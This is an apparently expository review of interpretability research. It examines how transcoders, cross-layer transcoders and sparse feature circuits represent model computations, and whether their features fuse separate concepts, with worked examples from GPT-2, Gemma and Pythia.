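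Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced MLP layer 10 with a transcoder. Using it, they found the same layer 9 attention head that Hanna and colleagues had found feeding the MLPs. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance. Each main feature activates on start years in a certain range and raises the scores of the years that follow. With fewer than 24 units, features performed better than the same number of neurons. The 24th feature raised the scores of all years about equally and made performance worse. Even the full transcoder did not match the original layer.

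It might seem that each of these features performs a small comparison. Simple arithmetic shows how little of one it can contain. When the start year is s, a feature's direct effect on the score of an end year e is

a(s) × g(e)

where a(s) is the feature's activation, which is never negative, and g(e) is a fixed weight. The start year can make the effect stronger or weaker, but can't change which end years the feature favours. After 1741, for example, the model should favour 45, and after 1748 it should not. No feature can raise 45 in the first case and lower it in the second. Moving the cut-off takes several features that are active for different start years. The same limit applies to a single neuron, so the comparison is spread over many units in both descriptions.

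A cross-layer transcoder produces a more fragmented picture. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained one with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and traced the prompt with the start year 1711. The feature with the largest effect on the ending 18 favours years after 12, especially those after 60, almost regardless of the start year. Another is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and favours endings between about 10 and 30. A third is active only when the start year is 11. Other features favour even numbers or multiples of 5, though neither property has an obvious role in comparing years.

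Goodfire describes the narrowest features as more like special-case lookups than the neurons in the earlier circuit are, and notes that they resemble the addition features in Haiku. But the parallelogram constraint gives no reason to expect such features here, because only one number in the prompt varies. Computing a unit that is active for all start years above 40 takes one step, as does computing one that is active only for 11. There is therefore less reason to treat the lookups as the model's own steps here than in addition.

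Goodfire's selection method could also explain why the features are narrow. It ranked features by their effect on one prompt, where the start year was 11, so features specific to 11 were more likely to rank highly than features specific to other years. Goodfire thinks that combining scores from many prompts might give a circuit closer to that of Hanna and colleagues. The feature for 11 may also be less narrow than it looks, since in ordinary text it is active after a range of other numbers too.

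## The MIT licence in Gemma 2 2B, where two dictionaries give two explanations

Goodfire could check its year features against a circuit that other researchers had already worked out. Most language model behaviours have no such reference circuit, but researchers can still trace one prompt with two dictionaries and compare the graphs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the study with the Boolean network, includes such a comparison for one word of the MIT licence. Only one of the two graphs indicates that the model simply recites that word from memory.

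The MIT licence is a short legal text that accompanies many open-source programs, so it appears many times in language models' training data. One sentence lists what users may do with the software, ending with "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Given the text up to "and/or", Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, predicts "sell" with a probability of almost 100%. The researchers wanted to know whether the model recites the licence using only a separate circuit or also uses what it learned about language in general.

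### Two graphs for one word

With per-layer transcoders (PLTs), two groups of features in late layers produce the prediction. One group raises the logits of every form of "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and raises the logits of many such verbs, including "edit", "build" and "sell", so "sell" is the only word that both groups promote.

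The verb group gets its input directly from the verbs already in the list and from some features for software and legal text. The "sell" group gets its input from features for the "and/or" construction and from separate features for the context of a software licence. Some edges also run directly from the licence's words to the "sell" group, which may be a memorised link. The researchers interpret the graph as general language circuits that are always active, plus a small memorised correction.

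The graph from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also has a "sell" feature, and one that is active at every comma in the licence's list of verbs. But these features get most of their input directly from features in layers 0 and 1 that either identify particular tokens or are active on nearly all text. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb group. This graph suggests that the model looks up the next word of a text it has memorised.

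The PLT explanation doesn't require the model to compute an AND. Suppose the "sell" group adds 7 to the logits of four forms of "sell", the verb group adds 7 to the logits of "sell" and ten other verbs, and all other tokens are too unlikely to matter.

| Active groups | Logit of "sell" | Probability of "sell" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 14 | 99% |
| "Sell" group only | 7 | 25% |
| Verb group only | 7 | 9% |
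| Neither | 0 | 7% |

The interaction contrast on logits is 14 − 7 − 7 + 0 = 0, so the effects of the two groups add, and the near-certainty comes from converting logits into probabilities. If the model works this way, a CLT feature that promotes "sell" only when a verb list occurs inside the MIT licence would be a fused node and would show a false interaction. The comma feature could be an example if it stays off in verb lists elsewhere.

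### What the verb features respond to

The best evidence for the PLT graph is that its verb features also activate on verb lists outside the licence. The researchers used a language model to write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. They were also active on a verb list in a licence the researchers had made up, which the model can't have memorised. The researchers argue that the verb step isn't specific to the MIT licence, so a CLT can't fairly absorb it into a memorised licence feature.

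They describe the verb features as clean and monosemantic, which seems too generous for at least one of them, feature 14442 in layer 22. According to Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, the tokens it promotes most are verbs such as "edit", "build", "install" and "sell". But it is active on 7.3% of all tokens, about 80 times the average for its dictionary, and lists of verbs are much rarer than that. One of its two automatic labels is "and, comma", and the other includes the preposition "to".

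These labels make sense if the feature signals that a plain verb form may come next, as in "to edit" or "cut and paste". The verbs in the licence are infinitives, since it grants the rights "to use, copy, modify" and so on. English infinitives look the same as most present-tense forms, so "present-tense verbs" may be the wrong label for a broader feature. The feature would then be less neatly defined, but this reading supports the researchers' main point that the step is not specific to the licence.

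If we picked one random token from each of 20 texts, a feature active on 7.3% of tokens would be off on all 20 about 22% of the time. The feature's inactivity on the 20 controls is therefore weak evidence that it responds only to verb lists. The 11 successes are better evidence, because chance alone would give one or two.

The researchers also steered the verb features at −0.7 times their strength. On the real licence, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". On the invented one, its predictions moved towards forms such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing". The model changed the verb's form but kept the verb itself, as one would expect if separate features determine the word and its form.

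However, this result follows largely from the features' direct effect on the output. One of the two steered features is in layer 25, the last of the model's 26 layers (numbering starts at 0), so no later attention or MLP layer could process the change. The other, in layer 22, directly promotes "sell" but doesn't have "selling" among its top tokens. Subtracting such a direction will lower "sell" relative to "selling", however the model produced "sell". The experiment confirms that the direction affects the verb's form, but it can't show that the model computes that form in a separate step.

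### Which layers the CLTs rely on

The researchers expected CLTs to favour early features in general, because giving an active feature another decoder adds little to the sparsity penalty. To test this, they trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 features per layer, of which 12 to 15 were active on average. Layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the number was similar across layers in the PLTs. They trained all the PLTs jointly on a summed loss, as a CLT requires, so joint training doesn't explain the difference.

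CLTs for other models have a different profile. In the Qwen3-8B dictionary from *Cross-Layer TopK*, the number of active features peaks at 14.4 in layer 16 of 36. A JumpReLU CLT trained for comparison peaks at 28.5 in the same layer. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review of replications by researchers from five organisations, reports in a training note that the number generally rises through the layers and drops sharply in the last few. Even for GPT-2 small, Goodfire found most feature activity in later layers, though only in a graph of one prompt about years.

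A peak in layer 0 is therefore not a general property of CLTs. The Qwen dictionary still supports the weaker claim that early layers have more active features than they need for their own reconstruction.

To measure how much of the attribution in Gemma 2 2B comes from each layer, the researchers built graphs with both dictionaries for a set of prompts divided equally among memorised texts, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. They added up the positive edges by the layer of their source feature. With PLTs, the running total grew roughly in a straight line from the first layer to the last. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

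The study's text gives 60 prompts, but the figure caption gives 45. Both numbers divide evenly into three groups, so it isn't clear which is right. The difference between the dictionaries is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on those 15 prompts.

The more serious problem is that the attribution would also move to the first layers if the CLT had removed only repeats and no real steps.

### Copenhagen, Denmark and the case for shorter graphs

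In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model should complete the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". The CLT moves the chain of seven Copenhagen features into layer 1, which removes duplicates. But this also hides the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features that appears in the PLT graph, and that exchange may be a real step.

A CLT that represents Copenhagen only in layer 1 can't show this exchange, because a Denmark feature in a later layer can't feed back into layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really has this exchange, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful. But the exchange could be an artefact of the PLTs, since the graph has an edge wherever one feature's decoder direction overlaps with another's encoder direction.

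They still prefer CLTs, largely because CLTs give shorter paths. They measure path length by counting the edges along which influence travels from the prompt's tokens to the output, giving stronger paths more weight. In their two graphs of the same capital-city analogy, the average path length is 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. The true gap may be wider, because tracing a path back stops at an error node. Long paths are more likely to be cut off this way, and PLT graphs lose more of their influence to errors.

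A reader of a shorter graph has fewer links to interpret and doesn't have to group the repeated features by hand. Short paths are also less likely to break, because a researcher can't trace a path back past a feature that is missing from the dictionary. If each feature had a 90% chance of being in the dictionary, a chain of seven would be complete only 48% of the time. A CLT graph can therefore show where a signal originates when the path in a PLT graph breaks off halfway.

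The replications mostly support the claim that CLTs leave less unexplained. *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports that, even with the same number of parameters, CLTs generally outperform PLTs on replacement score, the share of influence that avoids error nodes. It also describes PLT performance as "not dramatically worse" and lists as an open question what cross-layer connections correspond to in the model.

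A good replacement score doesn't show that the steps are right, though. The CLT for the Boolean network left out the second step but reconstructed every output perfectly, so no influence would come from errors and its score would be 1.

Perturbation tests are more informative. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They also compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. This is decent evidence that CLT graphs find connections that matter. It is weaker evidence on whether a long-range connection skips a step, because removing the source feature would weaken the target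 either way.

The case for CLTs is strongest when someone wants to know which parts of a prompt led to an answer. In the licence example, though, the question is whether the model uses a general step between the prompt and the answer. If the dictionary had removed that step, the graph would show a short path.

### Why the CLT could still be right about the licence

The researchers concede that Gemma may recite the licence with a shallow lookup, in which case the CLT graph is correct and the intermediate structure is an artefact of the PLTs. This is a realistic possibility because, in Olah's absolute-value experiment, a transcoder for a single layer learned a combination that the network never makes.

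According to Lange, CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, although these should be the simplest, and the team couldn't explain why. If this applies to the MIT licence prompt, the CLT graph may be unreliable for reasons unrelated to skipped steps.

The two dictionaries differ in size as well as in their reach across layers. The PLTs have 16,384 features per layer. The researchers used a CLT that Hanna and Piotrowski released in *Circuit Tracer Transcoders* for the layer-by-layer measurement, and presumably for the licence too. Its catalogue entry is labelled "98k", which apparently means about 98,000 features per layer, six times as many as the PLTs have.

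Larger dictionaries tend to split general features into specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features became less general as the CLTs grew. A search for one general verb feature in a large CLT could fail for the same reason, even if dozens of narrower features together did the same job.

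The CLT's training target includes the output of layer 22, so if the model writes a direction there that promotes plain verbs, the CLT has to reproduce it with some set of features or leave it in the error. The verb signal may therefore be present in the CLT even without a matching node. One could check by adding up what all the active CLT features write along that direction, on the licence and on ordinary lists of verbs.

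If both graphs are meant to show how the model reaches "sell", their disagreement means that at least one misstates or omits some steps. It doesn't show which one, and both could be wrong. It also doesn't show how often such conflicts occur, because the researchers chose the licence as an example of a conflict. They say they became suspicious after repeatedly failing to reproduce PLT results with CLTs, but they give no count.

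A comparison with dictionaries of equal size would be fairer. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined an open CLT for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features per layer, the same number as the PLTs. If the verb group appeared in that CLT's graph for the licence, its absence from the larger CLT's graph would more likely be due to dictionary size than to the cross-layer design.

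## Subject-verb agreement and occupation prediction in sparse feature circuits

The licence graphs each cover a single prompt. Sparse feature circuits, an older kind of diagram, average over many prompts and keep the model's own MLP and attention layers. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) presents circuits for two tasks where fused nodes could be misleading. In the first, a language model has to match a verb to a subject several words earlier, so it must keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural and of the clause in between. In the second, a classifier meant to recognise people's professions relies on their gender.

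### From prompt pairs to nodes

Marks and colleagues studied Pythia-70M, a six-layer open model, and Gemma 2 2B. They used separate SAEs for each attention layer's output, each MLP layer's output and the residual stream. As in attribution graphs, the SAEs' errors are nodes, so the model's output doesn't change.

The method starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" (the clean prompt) and "The teachers" (the patch prompt). A metric m summarises the output, here log P("are") − log P("is"). The indirect effect of a node a is

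IE(a) = m(clean prompt, with a set to its patch value) − m(clean prompt)

For example, a feature for plural nouns might be off for "The teacher". Its indirect effect is how far the model shifts towards "are" when researchers set the feature to the strength it has for "The teachers".

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every node. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using the slope of m at the clean prompt:

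IE(a) ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a_patch − a_clean)

The slope at one point can be misleading. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 0.5), where a is 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the patch prompt. The true effect is 0.5, but the slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching estimates zero. Integrated gradients averages the slope at ten points between 0 and 1. The slope is 1 at five of them and zero at the rest, which gives the correct 0.5. On 30 prompts, Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was significantly better, so they used it for their circuits. They average each node's estimated effect over all the prompt pairs and keep the nodes whose average, positive or negative, is larger in magnitude than a threshold.

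Integrated gradients can also understate an interaction. To save computation, the method processes nodes that don't depend on each other in parallel. Suppose it moves "red" and "square" from 1 to 0 together, and the output is the AND from the coloured-shapes example, ReLU(red + square − 1). The slope is 1 at only four of the ten points, so each feature gets an estimated effect of −0.4, although removing either one alone lowers the output by 1. If the output were red + square, each estimate would correctly be −1.

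### Edges as estimated effects

The edge from an upstream node u to a downstream node d has the estimated effect

IE(u→d) ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u_patch − u_clean)

where ∂d/∂u is the slope of d with respect to u when all the nodes between them stay fixed. The edge therefore estimates how much of u's effect on the output passes directly through d. A second threshold removes the weak edges.

An edge in an attribution graph is the exact amount that one feature adds to another in the local replacement model. In a sparse feature circuit, the real MLPs and attention layers lie between the nodes, so the effect attributed to a feature can include changes in where the model attends, and interactions can happen between nodes as well as inside them. In both kinds of graph, converging edges don't show whether a node needs all its inputs.

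### Agreement across a relative clause

After "The girls that the teacher sees", the model should prefer "have" to "has", although the nearest noun is singular. Marks and colleagues describe two pathways for this in both models. In the first, features detect the main subject's number and then promote all verb forms that match it. The second also starts with the subject's number, but attention moves this information to the last token of the relative clause, using features that detect the clause's boundaries. Later features then promote singular or plural verbs.

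When a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", each model uses almost the same circuit as it does for a relative clause. The two circuits share more than 85% of their features, including many that detect both prepositions and relative clauses.

To measure how much of the behaviour a circuit C explains, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value at that position and calculate

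faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. The score is 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the averages.

In sparse feature circuits, about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma explain most of the performance on agreement tasks. When the nodes are neurons instead, explaining half takes about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. These scores exclude the first third of the circuit, where nodes tend to respond to particular words that may not occur in the test prompts. The comparison also favours features because the feature circuits include error nodes, and each error node is a whole vector rather than one number. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupts the model.

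"Sparse Feature Circuits" measures a circuit's completeness by the faithfulness of what remains when the circuit is removed, which should be close to 0. Removing only a few feature nodes eliminates the model's performance, even with all the error terms left in place. Achieving the same effect by removing neurons takes hundreds of them in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The hand-labelled circuits are much less faithful. Their thresholds were chosen to keep the labelling manageable, which left 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, and both circuits have a faithfulness of 0.21. The two-pathway account is therefore based on circuits that explain about a fifth of the performance. The rest may work the same way, but we can't tell from these scores.

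Nor would a high score rule out fused nodes, since keeping or removing one affects both of its concepts together.

### Boundary features that vary with number

The prompts in each pair differ only in the subject's number. If a feature has the same activation on both, a_patch − a_clean is zero and so is its estimated effect. A feature that detected clause boundaries and was unaffected by number could therefore never enter the circuit, however much the model relied on it.

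In a simplified version of the second pathway, let n be 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and suppose the model's preference for a plural verb is w × n, where w is its attention to the subject. A boundary feature raises w from 0.1 to 0.8. Changing the subject from singular to plural raises the preference by 1.6 with the boundary feature and by 0.2 without it. The interaction contrast is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4, so the two concepts interact. But the boundary feature is equally active for both subjects, so it gets an effect of zero, and the circuit would leave it out and show only a number signal passing to the verb.

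The faithfulness score wouldn't reveal the omission either. The boundary feature has the same value at that position in every prompt, so setting it to its average changes nothing.

The boundary detectors in the published circuits therefore vary with the subject's number, at least on some prompts. A feature at the word "that" might be more active after "girls" than after "girl". If so, the label "relative clause detector" describes only one of the two concepts the feature carries. The variation could also be slight, since a small change in activation has a large estimated effect where the slope is steep. Measuring the same boundary feature's activation on sentences with and without a relative clause, for singular and plural subjects, would show how much it depends on the clause and how much on the subject's number.

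### Number and position in one Gemma feature

Gemma's circuit contains features that combine number with syntactic position, which Marks and colleagues call noun phrase number trackers. Their example, in the residual stream at layer 12, is active on the words of a noun phrase whose main noun is plural, but not on singular phrases inside it. These features promote matching verbs, especially at the last word of the noun phrase.

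A tracker is a fused node by definition, because it activates only when the main noun is plural and the current word is inside that noun's phrase. It may still describe the model's computation accurately. A signal meaning "the verb for a plural subject has not appeared yet" would help a model that reads one word at a time, and later layers could use that signal as a unit.

Alternatively, attention might copy an ordinary "plural" signal to each word of the phrase. The feature would then be active only inside noun phrases because nothing copies the signal elsewhere, and no unit would have to combine number with position. The labels and example texts fit both explanations.

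Marks and colleagues report no feature in Pythia that combines grammatical number with position. They don't discuss fused features in their limitations section, though they warn there that labels may vary between annotators. When they asked people to rate Pythia's features, the raters often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical context, such as plural nouns. The researchers labelled the circuits themselves, but this kind of mistake would be easy to make with a feature that combined a grammatical property with a position.

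Pythia does have a conjunctive feature in another circuit, which continues numbered lists. Some features in that circuit handle succession in general, while others detect that a particular number followed the same word earlier. In layer 5, these combine into a feature that predicts "4" after "3", but only in lists where the same text precedes each number, such as "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2" and "Chapter 3". The circuit shows the inputs separately, so the conjunctive feature doesn't hide their interaction.

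### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

For the second task, Marks and colleagues used a dataset of professional biographies. They trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier is a linear layer applied to the language model's averaged activations, and training it doesn't change the language model.

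Their editing method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), first finds the sparse feature circuit behind the classifier's answers. Since there are no prompt pairs here, it scores each feature by the effect of setting it to zero. A person then inspects each feature in the circuit and zeroes out the ones judged irrelevant. An optional last step retrains the linear layer on the original, ambiguous data. The researchers removed 55 of the 67 features in Pythia's circuit and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's.

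In the table, profession accuracy should be high. Gender accuracy should be close to 50%, which means the answer no longer depends on gender. The worst group is the one of the four where the classifier is least accurate.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
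| Random features removed | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched classifiers trained on data in which gender did not predict occupation. The person doing the editing never saw such data, but the researchers used it to choose which Gemma layer to classify from. They picked the layer where the original classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement.

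### Why a "female nurse" feature would be a problem

SHIFT either keeps or removes each feature. The choice is straightforward if gender and profession have separate features, but neither option is correct for a "female nurse" feature.

Suppose the activations contain a profession value (1 for nurses, −1 for professors) and a gender value (1 for women, −1 for men). The two always match in the training data, so the classifier might add them, with a positive score meaning "nurse". If the dictionary has a separate gender feature, removing it leaves the profession value. If the dictionary instead has one feature for each combination, a person can only keep or remove the "female nurse" and "male professor" features, because no other combinations occur in training.

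| Person | Separate features, gender removed | Fused features kept | Fused features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Male professor | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Female professor | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If gender has its own feature, removing it lets the classifier label male and female nurses and professors correctly. If the features fuse gender with profession, keeping them preserves the bias, and the classifier performs at chance on male nurses and female professors. Removing the fused features reduces it to chance on everyone, and retraining can't help because nothing then distinguishes the training examples.

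Marks and colleagues also tried removing neurons instead of features. They used the balanced data, which SHIFT doesn't have, to find the neurons most responsible for gender predictions, and removed as many neurons as SHIFT had removed features. Pythia's profession accuracy rose only to 75.5%, and its answers still matched gender 73.2% of the time. Gemma's profession accuracy fell slightly, to 65.1%. Their explanation is that the neurons most involved in predicting gender were also useful for predicting profession. Such neurons need not be active only when both concepts are present, but as with a fused feature, keeping them preserves gender information and removing them loses information about profession.

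The feature results suggest that "female nurse" features were not a major problem here. Removing 55 of the 67 features in Pythia raised profession accuracy by 27 percentage points, when it should have lowered it if fused features had held most of the profession information. In Gemma, profession accuracy was only 76% after SHIFT and before retraining, and the researchers say that removing the features damaged performance. Some of the removed features may have carried profession as well as gender. But removing features can also shift the classifier's scores towards one profession, and retraining the linear layer would fix either problem.

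There is weaker evidence that the features in the circuit were cleanly separated. SHIFT leaves the SAE errors and all the features outside the circuit in place, so the retrained classifier may have learned to predict profession from those. The final accuracy shows that the remaining activations contained usable information about profession and that retraining didn't bring the gender bias back.

The published examples include one feature that likely fuses two concepts, but it joins gender with biography rather than with profession. It detects words related to women in biographies of women and promotes words such as "husband" and "née". The researchers removed it. Every text in the task is a biography, so within this dataset the feature works as a plain gender feature, and removing it doesn't harm the profession signal.

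They kept a feature that is active on words such as "RN" and "nurse". The balanced data could be used to test whether this feature responds equally to male and female nurses, because they include the four groups that the interaction contrast requires. The paper reports accuracies for the whole classifier but doesn't make this comparison for individual features.

### Changing the country without changing the question

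Experiments that change one concept and leave another in place give stronger evidence that the concepts are separate. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports such experiments in Gemma 2 2B, using questions that combine a concept, such as China, with a relation, such as "capital city".

They collected the five most active SAE features at each token and layer, and linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then dropped features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary tokens and called the remaining connected groups components. To change an answer, they switched off the component for one concept or relation and amplified the component for another.

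Switching off the China component in a question about China's capital changed the model's top answer from "Beijing" to "Madrid", followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome". These are all capitals, so the relation remained after the country was removed. In a question about China's language, switching off China and amplifying Nigeria produced "English", Nigeria's official language.

| Task | Only the concept changed | Only the relation changed | Both changed |
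|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

If the two changes succeeded independently, changing both should work about 0.96 × 0.93 = 89% of the time for country facts, which is close to the measured 90%. For translation, the same calculation gives 74%, but the measured rate is ten points lower. Verb changes, such as forming the past tense or an antonym, mostly failed. In one case, the question asked for an antonym of "break", and the researchers tried to make the model capitalise "include" instead. The model answered "Exclude", a capitalised antonym of "include", so the old relation had mixed with the new one.

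The country results are good evidence that the model can use the two parts separately. A dictionary with only "China's capital" features would offer no way to remove China and keep the capital. However, Deng and colleagues defined each country component as the features shared by that country's components for different relations. That definition would discard a "China's capital" feature even if one existed. Separate features are therefore enough to change the answer, but fused features may also contribute to it.

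For verbs, the researchers got the best results by keeping a different component for each combination of verb and relation. That would make sense if the model or the dictionary represented some of those combinations as units. But the components were also less specific, since removing them lowered accuracy on the other two tasks to 73% and 64%. The experiments are small, with 10 countries, 11 words for translation and 8 verbs, and the researchers chose the components partly by hand.

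### Circuits that change from prompt to prompt

Averaging over prompts can make a circuit look more stable than it is. If the model uses one set of features on half of the prompts and another set on the rest, the averaged circuit can include both sets, even though the model never uses both on the same prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore builds a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task and measures how much the circuits overlap.

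They call a circuit consistent if most of its nodes recur across examples of the same task. To score consistency, they calculate the share of each example's circuit made up of nodes that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits, then average it across examples. They call a circuit specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. They tested six tasks, including addition, science questions and naming the recipient in a sentence about two people.

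In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits had an average consistency of 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neuron circuits. Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers had a consistency between 91% and 100% on every task, but they weren't specific to their tasks at all. Removing a task's own feature circuit lowered accuracy, measured relative to the original accuracy, by 28.3 percentage points more than removing another task's, compared with a gap of 29.7 points for neuron circuits. The main advantage of feature circuits was their smaller size, with an average of 226 nodes per task against 2,242 neurons.

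One would expect low consistency from a dictionary of fused features, because a feature for "plural subject in a legal text" would appear in far fewer circuits than one for "plural subject". But features that each represent a single concept would also vary between examples if the examples involved different concepts. In the two-person sentences, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, while removing each example's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, and that the features that identify the recipient differ between examples.

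They also tried SAEs with four times as many features on three of the tasks. If the low consistency came mainly from SAEs dividing general concepts into narrow combinations, the wider SAEs should have lowered it further. Consistency stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on addition. In the original comparison, features had their clearest advantage over neurons on addition, with a consistency of 41% for features against 4% for neurons.

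## Word-pair features in transcoders compared with the model's own neurons

Li and Subramani treated neurons as an alternative to features. Neurons can also be used to check features, because a transcoder replaces an MLP layer, which has neurons of its own. If a feature does the same job as a single neuron, the model itself combines the concepts that the feature combines. If the feature matches no neuron, the combination might exist only in the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski made this comparison for 13 open transcoders trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

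### Features that copy a neuron

All of these models have gated MLPs, like the Llama models in the addition example. A neuron's value is

a = σ(g) × u

Here g and u are the neuron's two weighted sums, with weights W_gate and W_up, and σ stays near zero for negative numbers and leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. When the neuron is strongly active, its value is therefore roughly g × u. The input direction that changes this product fastest is u·W_gate + g·W_up. When g and u are similar in magnitude, this is the direction of W_up + W_gate if u is positive, and of W_up − W_gate if u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for large positive values and one for large negative values. Each unit has its own encoder direction, and both use the neuron's output weights as their decoder.

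A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron, depending on the analysis. These features form a distinct cluster in most of the transcoders, but the cut-off is lenient. A feature that mixed two unrelated neurons equally would have a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it would narrowly pass the 0.7 cut-off.

With the cut-off at 0.7, neuron features make up 4% to 31% of the dictionary in the second half of each model's layers. They fire over ten times as often as other features, so their share of the features active at any moment is much larger, at 14% to 59%. That share is more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. In attribution graphs for nine of the transcoders, with the cut-off at 0.6, they make up 38% to 77% of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers. Neuron features are much less common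 in early layers.

A feature that matches one of the model's neurons can still fuse two concepts, but in that case the model itself fuses them. Features without a matching neuron, which make up most of every dictionary, are the harder cases.

### The test on 1,500 word pairs

"Social security" means something that neither "social" nor "security" means alone. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used 21 such compounds to look for neurons that respond to a pair of words but not to either word without the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the test to 1,500 pairs from a billion tokens of web text. From the pairs that occur at least 3,000 times, they chose those whose words appear together most often relative to their separate frequencies.

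For each pair, they collected 1,600 texts that contain it, 800 with the second word not preceded by the first, and 800 with the first word not followed by the second. These are three of the four conditions needed for the interaction contrast. They then looked for the single feature or neuron that best separates texts with the pair from the other two groups. They scored each by AUC, the probability that its value is higher on a random text with the pair than on a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

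A high AUC doesn't show that a unit represents the pair, so they also searched a large sample for the text that most strongly activates the chosen unit and checked whether that text contains the pair.

| Model | Units | AUC of best single unit, layers 0 to 5 | Top text contains the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.85–0.89 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope transcoder | 0.96–0.99 | 75.6% |
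| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.95–0.96 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Matryoshka transcoder | 0.98–0.99 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Neurons in routed experts | 0.87–0.96 | 20.1% |

The word-pair features in Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of dictionaries, are clear examples of fused nodes. The texts that activate them most contain the pair, and their high AUC shows that they are much less active when only one of the words is present.

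Shabalin and Piotrowski give the neurons' mean AUC as 0.988. The breakdown by layer suggests that this figure is for probes that combine eight neurons, which score between 0.98 and 0.99 in Gemma 3 4B. Single neurons score about 0.1 lower. Both scores are high, even though no neuron has a pair in its top text, because the test's texts without the pair are all near misses. A neuron that was moderately active on "social security" and far more active on recipes and the names of rivers would pass the test, because none of the 1,600 texts without the pair is likely to be about rivers.

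The 75.6% figure is specific to one transcoder. An ordinary transcoder for Qwen 3 4B has about the same AUC as the Matryoshka one, but its chosen features match the pair in only 2.6% of cases. Matryoshka training also requires smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the output on their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the gap comes more from the training method than from the quality of the features. If so, whether "social security" gets its own node depends partly on how the dictionary was trained.

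The model must combine the two words somewhere to treat "social security" as a government programme. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* shows three neurons in one layer that are all active on the phrase and mostly inactive when only one of the words is present. The paper interprets this as early layers merging words into phrases by summing the activations of neurons that each respond to many unrelated things. If so, a "social security" feature fairly summarises something the model does, even though no single neuron does it.

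It's less clear that this holds for all 1,500 pairs. The original 21 compounds all had a meaning of their own, whereas the larger set contains whatever words often occur together. "Public health", one of the examples, could largely mean "public" plus "health". A sparsity penalty also rewards fusing frequent pairs the most, whether or not the model does anything special with them. The test doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures what the features respond to, not how the model uses the two words.

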